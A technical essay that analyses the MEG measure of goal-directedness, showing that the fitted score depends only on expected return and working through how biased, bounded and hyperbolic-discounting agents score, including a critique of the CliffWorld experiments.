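The signed variant that MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplies MEG by the sign of E_π[U] − E_unif[U], the policy's return minus that of a uniformly random policy. This is always the sign of the fitted β, because the gain is concave in β and its slope at β = 0, where the softmax policy is the random one, equals the difference in returns. The fleeing mouse scores 0.69 under MEG and −0.69 under the signed variant, so the same behaviour can count as strong goal-directedness or strong aversion. If the modeller allowed only β ≥ 0, it would score 0 and count as no evidence of either, because the best remaining prediction would be the random one.

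The sign also distinguishes two cases that have the same unsigned score. The 80% mouse scored 0.044 both when two of three listed actions reach the cheese and when nine of ten do. Its signed scores are 0.044 and −0.044, because it beats a random chooser only in the first case. But if the nine actions are only different descriptions of the same movement, the negative score implies an aversion to cheese in a mouse that usually gets it. The sign makes no difference when a modeller tests a goal and its opposite and keeps the higher score, because one of the two always has a positive sign.

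*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a signed measure that doesn't use β. It compares the return an agent obtains with the return it could obtain by fully using its capabilities. An agent that fully uses them scores 1, random performance scores 0, and worse-than-random performance scores below 0, which the paper calls "anti-goal-directedness". An agent of limited ability can therefore still score highly. The measure doesn't require a model of the agent's errors, but unlike MEG, it requires an estimate of the agent's capabilities.

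### One β for every decision

MEG uses a single β for all the decisions it scores. β multiplies differences in utility, so the frequency of an error depends on how much utility it loses. At β = 1, a mouse choosing between two actions picks the worse one almost half the time when the utility difference is 0.1, but less than once in a hundred choices when the difference is 5. A mouse that errs 10% of the time regardless of the difference would need a different β for each size of difference.

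| Cost of the error | Error rate at β = 1 | β that gives a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.44 |

If this mouse faces the smallest and the largest of these decisions equally often, the best single β is 0.46, which predicts an error rate of 9% for the large decision and 49% for the small one. The fit is closer for the large decision because the algorithm matches returns, and nearly all of the lost return comes from that decision. Over one decision of each kind, the score is 0.39 nats, while a predictor who knew that the mouse errs 10% of the time would score 0.74. The score under the softmax rule is therefore only about half of what is achievable, although the mouse pursues its goal equally reliably in both decisions.

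An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues suggests that the loss can be much larger. In a small grid, an agent must reach a goal square worth +10 while avoiding a cliff worth −10, with a penalty of 1 elsewhere and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent further than it intended. With a single goal square, the optimal policy had a MEG of 37.8, while an ε-greedy policy with ε at 0.1 had a MEG of 2.4. If each position offers four moves and one is best, a predictor given the error rate would keep about three quarters of the gain, so noise alone does not explain the drop. The drop is probably so large because the agent errs beside the cliff as often as anywhere else. Only a low β can accommodate those costly errors, but it predicts the agent's ordinary steps badly.

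People do not have one β either. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had students choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. After four plays dictated by the experimenters, the students had either one free choice or six. On the first free choice, they picked the machine with the lower observed average more often when they had six choices, since they could use what they learned in later choices. Wang and Wilson modelled the errors as random logistic noise, which for two options gives the softmax rule with β inversely proportional to the spread of the noise. The fitted spread was larger with six choices left, so a β fitted to both conditions together would be too high for that condition and too low for the one-choice condition.

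Wang and Wilson point out that this change need not be a change in noise. The students may instead have given the observed payouts less weight, since weakening the reward signal has the same effect on choices as strengthening all the noise. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) reports that people's fitted β was lower when wins or losses were noisier, but did not change with how volatile the outcomes were.

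If each situation had its own β, the score would lose its connection to the goal. When two actions differ in value, some β, positive or negative, reproduces any mixture of them. With a free β in every two-action situation, the score would therefore be the same for every goal that gives the two actions different values. With one shared β, a goal leads to testable predictions about how common errors should be in each situation.

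### Averaging over β

Fitting β to the behaviour being scored inflates the score when the record is short. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score calculated from a record as an unbiased estimate of MEG. That is true for a β chosen beforehand, but not for one fitted to the same record. A mouse that decides where to go by tossing a fair coin has a MEG of 0. Over ten runs, however, it will usually go to the cheese more or less than half the time, and fitting β to a difference in either direction raises the score. The estimate averages 0.05 nats per run after ten runs and about 0.005 after a hundred, and the bias disappears as the record grows. Fitting β on some runs and computing the score on others would prevent the inflation.

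The Bayesian alternative is to assign a prior probability to each value of β and average the likelihood over them:

score = log ∫ p(β) · [likelihood of the record under π_β / likelihood under the uniform baseline] dβ

Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in eight runs out of ten. With the best-fitting β, the total gain is 1.93 nats. Averaging over β, with a prior that makes every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, gives 0.73 nats, because many values of β predict the results badly. A mouse that succeeds in five runs out of ten scores 0 with the fitted β and −1.00 with averaging. Averaging can therefore give evidence against a goal, which MEG's maximum never does. With eighty successes in a hundred runs, the totals are 19.3 and 17.0, so the choice of method matters proportionally less as the number of runs grows.

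Averaging requires a prior, and a prior over β brings back the problem of units. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to β = 0.5 and β = 1. The mouse with eight successes then scores 1.73 nats with utilities of +1 and −1, but 1.02 nats with utilities of +2 and −2. The modeller can avoid this by putting the prior on a quantity without units, such as the success rate, as in the example above.

The prior also determines how failures are scored. If it covers only success rates between 50% and 100%, ten successes in ten runs score 5.23 and ten failures score −2.40, whereas the best-fitting β gives both 6.93. A measure by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that compares agents with devices averages over ε in an ε-greedy model rather than over β. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a fully known policy, so there is no sampling error to overfit, and maximising over β is simpler.

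### What a fitted temperature absorbs

A prior can also limit how much behaviour a model attributes to noise. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) fitted models of near-optimal judgement to people's answers in a perceptual task. The models included a lapse rate, the fraction of trials on which a person guesses. With priors on the noise parameters, the average lapse rate was 3.7% and the estimated departure from optimal computation was 18.1%. Without the priors, the lapse rate rose to 13.7% and the departure from optimality fell to 11.7%. For some people the fitted lapse rate exceeded 50%, which the researchers considered unrealistic. The models without priors had attributed some of the faulty computation to guessing.

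A lapse rate is closer to ε than to β, but β can play the same role. The review *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* (2022) warns that a high level of fitted decision noise may mean that the model is wrong, for example because patients follow a simple rule of thumb. Such a patient may be entirely predictable and still have a low β. A good fit does not rule out a wrong model. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) fitted common learning models to simulated behaviour that the models did not completely describe. The models could pass a range of standard tests of fit and still give biased estimates of the parameters they included.

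The missing part may be randomness in learning. A person who learns the values of options by trial and error can err while learning as well as while choosing, and a model with only a temperature puts both kinds of error into β. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) estimated the two separately. In a more volatile environment, people's choices became more variable while their learning became more precise, and a single β would combine these opposite changes.

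A difference in fitted β between people may also reflect a difference in what they want. The simulations in *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* include simulated people who differ in how strongly they respond to winning or losing a dollar. If the fitted model leaves out this sensitivity, differences in it show up as differences in β, because choices depend only on the product of β and value. Someone who cares less about money then appears to choose more randomly.

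Some omissions do less damage. In one test in *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, the simulated agents tended to repeat their previous choice, and the fitted model had no term for this tendency. Its estimates of the parameters it shared with the agents' model were still reasonably close to the true values.

Wang and Wilson estimated how much of the apparent noise in students' choices on a slot-machine task came from regularities that their model lacked. In their example, a person who avoids restaurants where an ex is eating follows a fixed rule, but the choices look random to an observer who doesn't know the rule. They gave each student the same games twice, several minutes apart, without saying that the games were repeated. If the errors followed entirely from what the students saw, the students would make the same choice both times. If the errors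 were independent noise, a student who picked the worse machine with probability p would choose differently the second time with probability 2p(1 − p). The actual rate of inconsistency fell between these two predictions.

Using a model with both kinds of noise, Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the variability came from a fixed response to the games, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Up to 86% was random or came from causes unrelated to the games, such as where the students happened to look. So most of what the temperature captured in this task behaved like noise, as the softmax rule assumes. The 14% is probably an underestimate, because in tests on simulated data their method recovered only about two thirds of the true spread of the fixed component. Correcting the real estimate by the same factor would raise the share to about a quarter.

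## What the fitted score depends on: the return and nothing else

Once the modeller has chosen a utility function and fitted β, two policies that obtain the same expected return in the same problem have the same MEG score, however different their actions are. MacDermott and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

### Why only the return matters

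Suppose a mouse passes two junctions. If it goes left at the first, each arm of the next junction has a crumb worth 1. If it goes right, one arm of the next junction has cheese worth 2 and the other has nothing. With β = 1, the value of a junction under a soft-optimal policy is the logarithm of the sum of exp(value) over its arms. That gives log(e + e) = 1.69 for the left-hand junction, log(e² + 1) = 2.13 for the right-hand one, and 2.63 for the start.

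A turn's log-probability is the value of the place it leads to minus the value of the junction where the mouse turns. On the way to the cheese, the first turn has a log-probability of 2.13 − 2.63 = −0.50, and the second has 2 − 2.13 = −0.13. When we add the two, the 2.13 cancels and leaves 2 − 2.63 = −0.63. The intermediate value cancels in this way on every route, so the log-probability of a whole route is its return minus 2.63.

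In general, the soft-optimal policy has log π_β(a | s) = β · (Q(a, s) − V(s)), where Q(a, s) is the expected reward of the current step plus the expected soft value of the next state. If we add these terms over a whole run and average over the real policy's behaviour, every soft value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The result is

E_π[ Σ log π_β(a | s) ] = β · (E_π[U] − V_β)

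where E_π[U] is the policy's expected return and V_β is the soft value of the start. Gleave and Toyer derive the same expression while showing that two formulations of inverse reinforcement learning agree. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) does the cancellation route by route for deterministic environments.

To get the gain over the uniform baseline, we subtract the baseline's log-likelihood, which is −T log n for T decisions with n actions each:

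gain(β) = β · E_π[U] − K(β), where K(β) = β · V_β − T log n

K(β) depends on the environment, the utility function and β, but not on the policy. MEG is the largest value of the gain over all β, so the policy affects it only through the expected return.

In the maze, K(β) is 2 log((1 + exp(β)) / 2). One mouse always goes right at the first junction and then finds the cheese three times out of four. Another goes to the cheese half the time and to a crumb the other half. Both have an expected return of 1.5, so for both the best β is log 3, about 1.10, and the score is 0.262 nats.

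The gradient that MacDermott and colleagues use in their algorithm, the real policy's return minus the soft-optimal policy's, leads to the same conclusion. Since the gain is 0 at β = 0, adding up the slopes from there gives

gain(β) = β · E_π[U] − ∫₀^β E_πb[U] db

The integral covers only the soft-optimal policies, so K(β) is the area under the curve of their returns and is the same for every system that faces the problem.

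If the soft value of the next state is multiplied by a discount factor γ, the terms cancel only if we also multiply the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t. Gleave and Toyer do this, and they note that the resulting "discounted likelihood" is not a proper probability distribution. The definition by MacDermott and colleagues avoids this problem because it has no discount factor. Under that definition, a modeller who wants later rewards to count for less can make the later utilities smaller.

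The result is exact for a policy's average behaviour, but only approximate for a few runs in a random environment. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese and a gust carries it into the empty arm. The softmax rule gave the turn a high probability, but the return is 0. The log-likelihood of a single run therefore depends on the return with luck removed, where luck is the difference between the soft values of the states the mouse reached and their expected values. Luck averages to zero over many runs, which is why Gleave and Toyer treat the cancellation as a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

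### What follows from this

For a known utility function, one could compute a system's MEG from its average return without observing any of its actions, provided that one can also run soft-optimal policies in the same environment. This is strange, because MacDermott and colleagues define MEG by how well a goal predicts a system's decisions.

For a given goal and environment, MEG increases with the return among systems that do better than a random chooser. This is because the slope of the score with respect to the return is the fitted β, which is positive for these systems. Among systems that do worse than random, a lower return means a higher score. The signed variant rises with the return throughout, so a plot of a reinforcement learning agent's signed score during training would show its return on a different vertical scale.

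MEG provides information that the return does not when the problems or the goals differ. A mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time scores 0.19 if it has two options. If it has ten options, only one of them correct, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine, it scores 1.36. Its score is higher with ten options because random choice would reach the same 80% success rate far less often.

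Because the score depends only on return, it can also differ greatly between nearly identical policies. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen when the policies take different actions in the starting state and so spend their time in different regions. For example, two mice in the maze might both go straight to the cheese if they found themselves at the right-hand junction. One goes right at the start, obtains a return of 2 and scores 1.39, the maximum for two decisions with two options. The other goes left at the start and obtains 1, exactly the average return of a random chooser, so it scores 0 despite making the same first choice every time.

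### How improbable the return would be by chance

Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions by tossing a coin. The probability that it reaches the cheese at least 80 times in 100 runs is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The negative logarithm of this probability, divided by the number of runs, is 0.213. For at least 800 successes in 1,000 runs, it is 0.196. As the number of runs grows, it approaches 0.193, the MEG of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time.

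For any single decision, K(β) is the logarithm of the average of exp(β · u(a)) over all the actions. MEG is the maximum over β of β times the return minus K(β), which is the *rate function* of the return under random choice in large-deviation theory, the branch of probability theory that studies extreme averages. The rate function gives the exponential rate at which the probability of an average at least as high as the return shrinks as the number of trials grows. For returns below the random average, it gives the rate for an average at least that low.

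If the mouse can face several situations with different utilities, the same interpretation holds as long as each situation comes up as often as usual. It also holds for sequences of decisions in a deterministic environment, with whole routes in place of single actions.

In a stochastic environment, such as one with wind, a random walker might reach the goal because it happened to choose well or because the wind blew the right way. K(β) averages the soft values over the wind's possible effects, so the score reflects only luck in the choices. It measures how improbable it is that random choices would be as good as the system's when the wind blows as often as it normally does.

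This makes precise what MacDermott and colleagues mean by calling a performance an accident. A high score rules out random choice as the source of the system's return, while a low score means that random choice could fairly easily have produced the same return, whether or not it did.

The table gives the scores for the mouse in the corridor, with utilities of +1 and −1.

| Success rate | Expected return | Fitted β | MEG (nats) | Share of the maximum |
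|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | ∞ | 0.693 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 2.30 | 0.637 | 92% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.47 | 0.495 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.368 | 53% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.193 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The score falls steeply as the success rate drops from 100%. One error in a hundred lowers the mouse's score by 8%, and one in ten lowers it by nearly half. Near a 50% success rate, the same change makes almost no difference, and a mouse that succeeds 51% of the time scores 0.0002.

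Counting possible records explains the shape of the curve. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to make 100 choices between two directions. Only one is flawless, 100 contain exactly one error, and 4,950 contain exactly two. A record with one error is therefore 100 times easier to obtain by chance than a flawless one, so the first error lowers the score from 69.3 nats by log 100 = 4.6 nats. The second error lowers it by another 3.9. The fiftieth lowers it by 0.02, because records with 49 and 50 errors are almost equally common.

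The slope of the score with respect to return is the fitted β, which grows without limit as the return approaches its maximum. So a slight fall in return lowers the score of an agent that nearly always does the right thing much more than that of a mediocre agent. With more actions to choose from, the first error lowers the score even more, because there are more ways to make it. For example, in 28 decisions with four options each, there are 84 ways to make exactly one error.

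### What the score leaves out

A predictor who knew the system's policy exactly would gain at least as much over the uniform baseline as the best softmax prediction does. That predictor's gain is the policy's *total predictability*. It equals T log n minus the entropy of the policy, so it is 0 for a system that chooses uniformly at random and T log n for one whose situation determines every action.

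Total predictability splits into two parts. If π* is the fitted softmax policy, then

E_π[ Σ (log π − log(1/n)) ] = E_π[ Σ (log π* − log(1/n)) ] + E_π[ Σ (log π − log π*) ]

The first term on the right is the MEG score. The second is the *misfit*, the regularity in the behaviour that the softmax rule does not predict. It is the relative entropy of the real policy with respect to the fitted one, summed over the decisions, so it cannot be negative.

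The fitted policy is the highest-entropy policy with the same return as the real one. The MEG score is therefore T log n minus the fitted policy's entropy, and the misfit is the fitted policy's entropy minus the real policy's. Any order in the behaviour beyond what the return requires adds to the misfit.

The mouse with three paths worth 0, 1 and 2 shows how different the totals can be. Each of the four mice in the table averages 1.5.

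| Behaviour | Total predictability | MEG | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the softmax rule with β = 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Splits its choices evenly between the two better paths | 0.405 | 0.197 | 0.208 |
| Takes the best path 75% of the time and the worst 25%, at random | 0.536 | 0.197 | 0.339 |
| Takes the worst path whenever a light is on (25% of runs) and the best path otherwise | 1.099 | 0.197 | 0.901 |

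A well-informed observer could predict everything the last mouse does, but the softmax rule accounts for less than a fifth of that predictability. The mouse's low score comes entirely from the paths it takes when the light is on, and the score would be the same if it chose those paths at random.

A low score with low total predictability indicates that the behaviour is mostly noise. A low score with a large misfit shows that the behaviour has some other pattern, which could be a systematic error in pursuing this goal or the pursuit of a different one. The misfit does not distinguish between these. Computing the misfit also requires the system's action probabilities, or a record long enough to estimate them, whereas MEG requires only the return.

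### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms in CliffWorld, a windy grid with four rows and ten columns. A cliff runs along the top row between the agent's starting corner on the left and the goal on the right. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. With probability 0.3, the wind moves the agent one square further up than it intended, towards the cliff.

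Each policy received two scores. The known-utility score is MEG for the environment's own reward. For the unknown-utility score, the algorithm also fits the utility function, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units that assigns a utility to each state. It adjusts the network and β together to predict the policy as well as possible. This score depends on the network's random starting point, so the reported value is an average over several runs.

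In the first experiment, the agent followed ε-greedy policies. The last column below is the unknown-utility score minus the known-utility score. No prediction can score higher than the policy's total predictability. Apart from estimation error, the unknown-utility score is therefore a lower bound on total predictability, and the last column is a lower bound on the misfit.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Misfit of the known utility, at least |
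|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 | 23.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 | 15.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 | 10.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 | 0.08 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude from this experiment that goal-directedness falls towards 0 as the policy becomes less optimal. The table supports that, but the known-utility score starts surprisingly low. At ε = 0.1 the agent takes the best action about nine times in ten, yet the reward it is pursuing accounts for at most 9% of its predictability.

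An optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment. If that experiment used the same settings, an error rate of about one in ten lowered the score by 94%, to 2.4. At a score of 37.8, a typical run is about 26 quadrillion times as likely under the softmax prediction as under random guessing. At 2.4, it is 11 times as likely.

Errors beside the cliff probably cause most of the drop by lowering the return. The goal square adjoins the end of the cliff, so an agent that has reached the goal must keep choosing correctly to stay there. An agent that wandered almost at random but kept away from the top row would lose only 1 per step. If the ε-greedy agent's return is not much better than that, the most random policy with the same return is nearly a random walk that avoids the cliff. Such a policy predicts little of what the ε-greedy agent does. MacDermott and colleagues do not report the returns,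 so this explanation remains untested, but the score can only have fallen because the return did.

The known-utility score also rises slightly at the end of the table, from 0.001 at ε = 0.8 to 0.008 at ε = 0.9. Unless this is numerical error, the return at ε = 0.9 must be further from a random chooser's return than it was at ε = 0.8. The most likely reason is that it has dropped below the random chooser's return, which would make the signed variant of the score negative.

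In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied the goal region from one to four squares along the top row and the back column, and measured an optimal policy for each.

| Length of the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Every policy here is optimal for its reward, but the scores differ by a factor of more than two. For an optimal policy, the known-utility score equals T log n minus the entropy of the most random optimal policy, so ties between equally good ways of acting lower the score. With two goal squares, for example, an agent may be able to move from one to the other without losing any return. MacDermott and colleagues similarly interpret a lower score as meaning that a good return is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more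 policies do well on the reward.

The paper describes the score as decreasing when the task becomes easier, but adding the fourth square raises it from 16.8 to 18.9. The paper does not discuss this. Perhaps the extra square makes a higher return possible, and fewer policies achieve the new maximum than achieved the old one. If so, an easier goal is not always one that more policies fulfil perfectly.

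The unknown-utility score hardly changes with the length of the region. Under the optimal policy, the agent goes to the nearest goal squares and stays near them, as MacDermott and colleagues show with a plot of how often it visits each square. A utility function that rewards only those squares therefore predicts the behaviour better than the real reward does. With three goal squares, the real reward has a misfit of at least 33.6 − 16.8 = 16.8 nats, so the softmax rule predicts at most half of what could be predicted about an agent that pursues its goal perfectly.

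With one goal square, the order is reversed, and the fitted utility scores 34.3 against 37.8 for the real one. The fitted utility should score at least as high if the network can represent the real reward, but the search over networks can end at a local optimum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore present the unknown-utility score as a lower bound.

The paper doesn't give enough detail to turn these lower bounds into exact figures. It omits the number of steps in a run, the number of moves available in each square, and the exact definition of ε, and it refers readers to the code for the hyperparameters. If each square has four moves, the score of 37.8 requires a run of at least 28 decisions, because 27 × log 4 is only 37.4.

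The definition of ε also matters. An agent that errs may pick at random from all the moves, including the best one, or only from the others. Over 28 decisions with four moves each, total predictability at ε = 0.1 would be 29.1 nats under the first convention and 26.6 under the second. At ε = 0.7, the figures are 3.3 and 0.18, so the unknown-utility score of 0.10 would capture almost none of the predictability under the first convention but more than half under the second.

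There seems to be no published replication of these experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also uses a grid world, in which a language model navigates towards a goal. It compares the agent's behaviour with optimal policies across different grid sizes, obstacle densities and goal structures, and finds that performance scales with task difficulty.

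## How biased and bounded pursuers score

A *biased pursuer* makes systematic errors in pursuing its goal, like a driver who always underestimates the traffic on a familiar road. A *bounded pursuer* has too little knowledge, memory or time to plan well. If the modeller tests either kind of system against its actual goal, the score depends only on the system's return, so a bias affects the score only by lowering the return. A bias that lowers the return very little usually leaves the score almost unchanged. If the return drops to what a random chooser would obtain, the system looks random. If it drops further, the best-fitting β is negative, and the system looks as if it were pursuing the opposite goal.

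A single habit can have all three effects. If a mouse in the corridor always turns right, wherever the cheese is, the effect depends on how often the modeller puts the cheese on the right.

| Runs with the cheese on the right | Return | Fitted β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 2.30 | 0.637 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.69 | 0.193 |
| 1% | −0.98 | −2.30 | 0.637 |

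The mouse behaves the same way in every row, and an observer who knew its habit would gain 0.693 nats each time. The rows differ only in how well the habit fits the corridor. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system only under the conditions in which it was observed.

The next table compares five pursuers. We assume each has exactly the goal that the modeller tests. In the mouse cases, the cheese is on each side equally often.

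| Pursuer | Return | Random chooser's return | Fitted β | MEG (nats) | Total predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer: always takes the option worth 0.8 from options worth 1, 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.124 | 1.099 |
| Lopsided mouse: always correct when the cheese is on the right, 60% correct when it is on the left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.193 | 0.357 |
| Mouse that always turns right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
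| Mouse that confuses left and right | −1 | 0 | −∞ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Myopic planner: takes 1 now instead of moving on to a choice between 3 and 0 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.23 | 0.028 | 0.693 |

### Settling for less

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds on Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality. An agent generally cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures, so it settles for one that looks adequate given its understanding and resources. The satisficer in the table looks through its options in a fixed order and takes the first one worth at least 0.7. The option worth 0.8 comes before the option worth 1, so the satisficer always takes the 0.8 option.

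Suppose a satisficer always takes the second-best of three options, which are worth 1, 0.8 and 0. The softmax rule fits this agent best at β = log 4, about 1.39, where it gives the options probabilities of 50%, 38% and 12%. The uniform baseline gives each option 33%, so the satisficer scores log(0.377 / 0.333) = 0.124 nats. A predictor that knew the agent always takes the second-best option would gain 1.099 nats over the baseline. An agent that randomly takes the best option 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time also averages 0.8 and also scores 0.124, even though it sometimes gets nothing.

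No choice of β gives the satisficer a much better score. If β is positive, the best option is always more likely than the second-best, so the second-best never gets as much as half the probability. With three or more options, an agent that always takes the second-best therefore scores less than log n − log 2, however small its loss. If the middle option is worth 0.99 instead of 0.8, the satisficer gives up a hundredth of the best option's value but scores 0.377, about a third of the 1.099 that a perfect chooser gets.

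The effect of a small utility loss on the score depends on how easily random choice could match the agent's performance. A mouse that errs in one run out of a hundred keeps 92% of its maximum score, because random choice would rarely do as well. But an agent that gives up a tiny amount of utility on every choice can lose most of its score, because an agent choosing at random between the two best options would do just as well.

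The score depends on the order of the options too. If the option worth 1 comes first, the satisficer always takes it and scores 1.099. If the order is random, it takes each of the two good options half the time and scores 0.329, out of a total predictability of 0.405. The satisficer uses the same threshold of 0.7 in all three cases, but its scores differ by a factor of nearly nine.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* divides an agent's gain over random choice by the largest gain its capabilities allow. If the satisficer is capable of finding the best option, it scores 0.5 when the middle option is worth 0.8, and 0.97 when it is worth 0.99. These scores are closer to the ordinary judgement that the satisficer is doing nearly everything it could in the second case. If it cannot look past the first acceptable option, it scores 1 in both cases.

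### Errors on one side

The lopsided mouse succeeds in 80% of runs overall and gets the same score as a mouse that errs equally often on both sides. Because the softmax rule has a single β and the two sides are equally valuable, it predicts an 80% success rate on each. When the cheese is on the right, this prediction gains 0.470 nats over the baseline. When the cheese is on the left, it loses 0.085 nats, because the mouse does only slightly better than chance there and the prediction is overconfident. The average gain is 0.193 nats, whereas an observer who knew about the lopsidedness would gain 0.357.

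The softmax rule captures a little over half of the predictability in the lopsided mouse's behaviour, a much larger share than it captures for the satisficer. The mouse is partly random, so its behaviour contains less regularity that the rule could fail to capture.

A mouse that always turns right has the same kind of bias in an extreme form. It succeeds half the time, so the best β is 0, and the model predicts left and right with equal probability wherever the cheese is. This mouse gets the same score as one that chooses by coin toss, but its total predictability is 0.693, compared with 0 for the coin-tossing mouse. The misfit therefore distinguishes the two mice, but it doesn't show whether the mouse that always turns right wants the cheese and has a strong habit or has no interest in cheese.

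### Returns below chance

The mouse that confuses left and right might smell the cheese and decide to go towards it, but turn the wrong way because the signals from its nostrils are crossed. It never gets the cheese, so it gets the same score as the mouse that flees the cheese, 0.693 (−0.693 under the signed variant), and the same misfit of 0. The fitted model describes a mouse that avoids cheese perfectly.

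This error is harder to notice than the others because the softmax rule fits the behaviour perfectly, so there is no large misfit to show the modeller that the rule has missed something. The modeller can distinguish the two explanations only by observing a different situation. With cheese straight ahead, for example, a mouse with crossed signals should walk up to it, but a mouse that dislikes cheese should not.

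The myopic planner also falls below chance, but because it considers only the reward of the current step. Suppose its first choice is between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 that leads to a second choice between 3 and 0. It takes the 1. So that every run has two decisions, taking the 1 leads to a choice between two empty arms, where the planner picks at random. The four possible routes return 1, 1, 3 and 0, so a random chooser averages 1.25, while the planner always gets 1.

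Since the planner's return is only 1, the best β is negative, −(log 2)/3 or about −0.23. The rule then predicts that the planner takes the 1 with a probability of 51%, against the baseline's 50%, and the score is 0.028. The planner takes the 1 every time, so its total predictability is 0.693. The fitted model describes an agent that slightly prefers less reward, but the planner takes every reward it can see, and would take the 3 if it started at the second choice.

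Changing the size of the later reward changes the diagnosis, although the planner's behaviour at the first step stays the same:

| Later reward | Random chooser's return | Fitted β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.23 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 25.5 | −0.05 | 0.269 |

At 1.5 the planner seems to pursue reward weakly, and at 100 it seems to avoid reward much more strongly than at 3. In each case it makes the same mistake of ignoring the second step.

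### Temptation and delay

People make comparable mistakes about the future. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that discount hyperbolically, for example by valuing an outcome d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives it takes the $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that extensive work in the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes humans better than the exponential discounting usual in the field, under which preferences stay consistent over time.

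Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* agent assumes that its future self will rank the options as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own changes of mind. In their example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest way, gives in at the shop and eats doughnuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that she would do the same and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

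To score Alice and Beth, let the café be worth 1 by the short route and 0.9 by the long one, the doughnuts 0.5, and going hungry 0, and treat the whole trip as a single choice among the four. Beth's return is 0.9 and she scores 0.390, out of a total predictability of 1.386. Alice's return is 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 that a random chooser would average, so she scores 0.031 with a β of −0.62. They have similar preferences and the same tendency to give in to nearby temptations, but only Beth gets a positive β, because she knows about the tendency and can work around it. The result depends on the values chosen. If the doughnuts were worth 0.7, Alice's return would be slightly above chance.

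When Evans and colleagues had a program infer Alice's preferences and biases together from her path, it found two possible explanations, that her choices were very noisy or that she was naive. MEG can only give the first explanation, since β is its only free parameter. Human judges favoured the second. After seeing two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café, 120 people rated several explanations of Alice's and Beth's paths. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In a second experiment without this background, explanations based on false beliefs or other preferences were more common, such as that Alice had not known about a closer doughnut shop.

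In a post on the pitfalls of inferring people's values from their behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, but she puts it off for eight days and does it on the last. They gave this record to a model that assumes optimal choice with softmax noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model returned to roughly its initial estimate of how much she cared and attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

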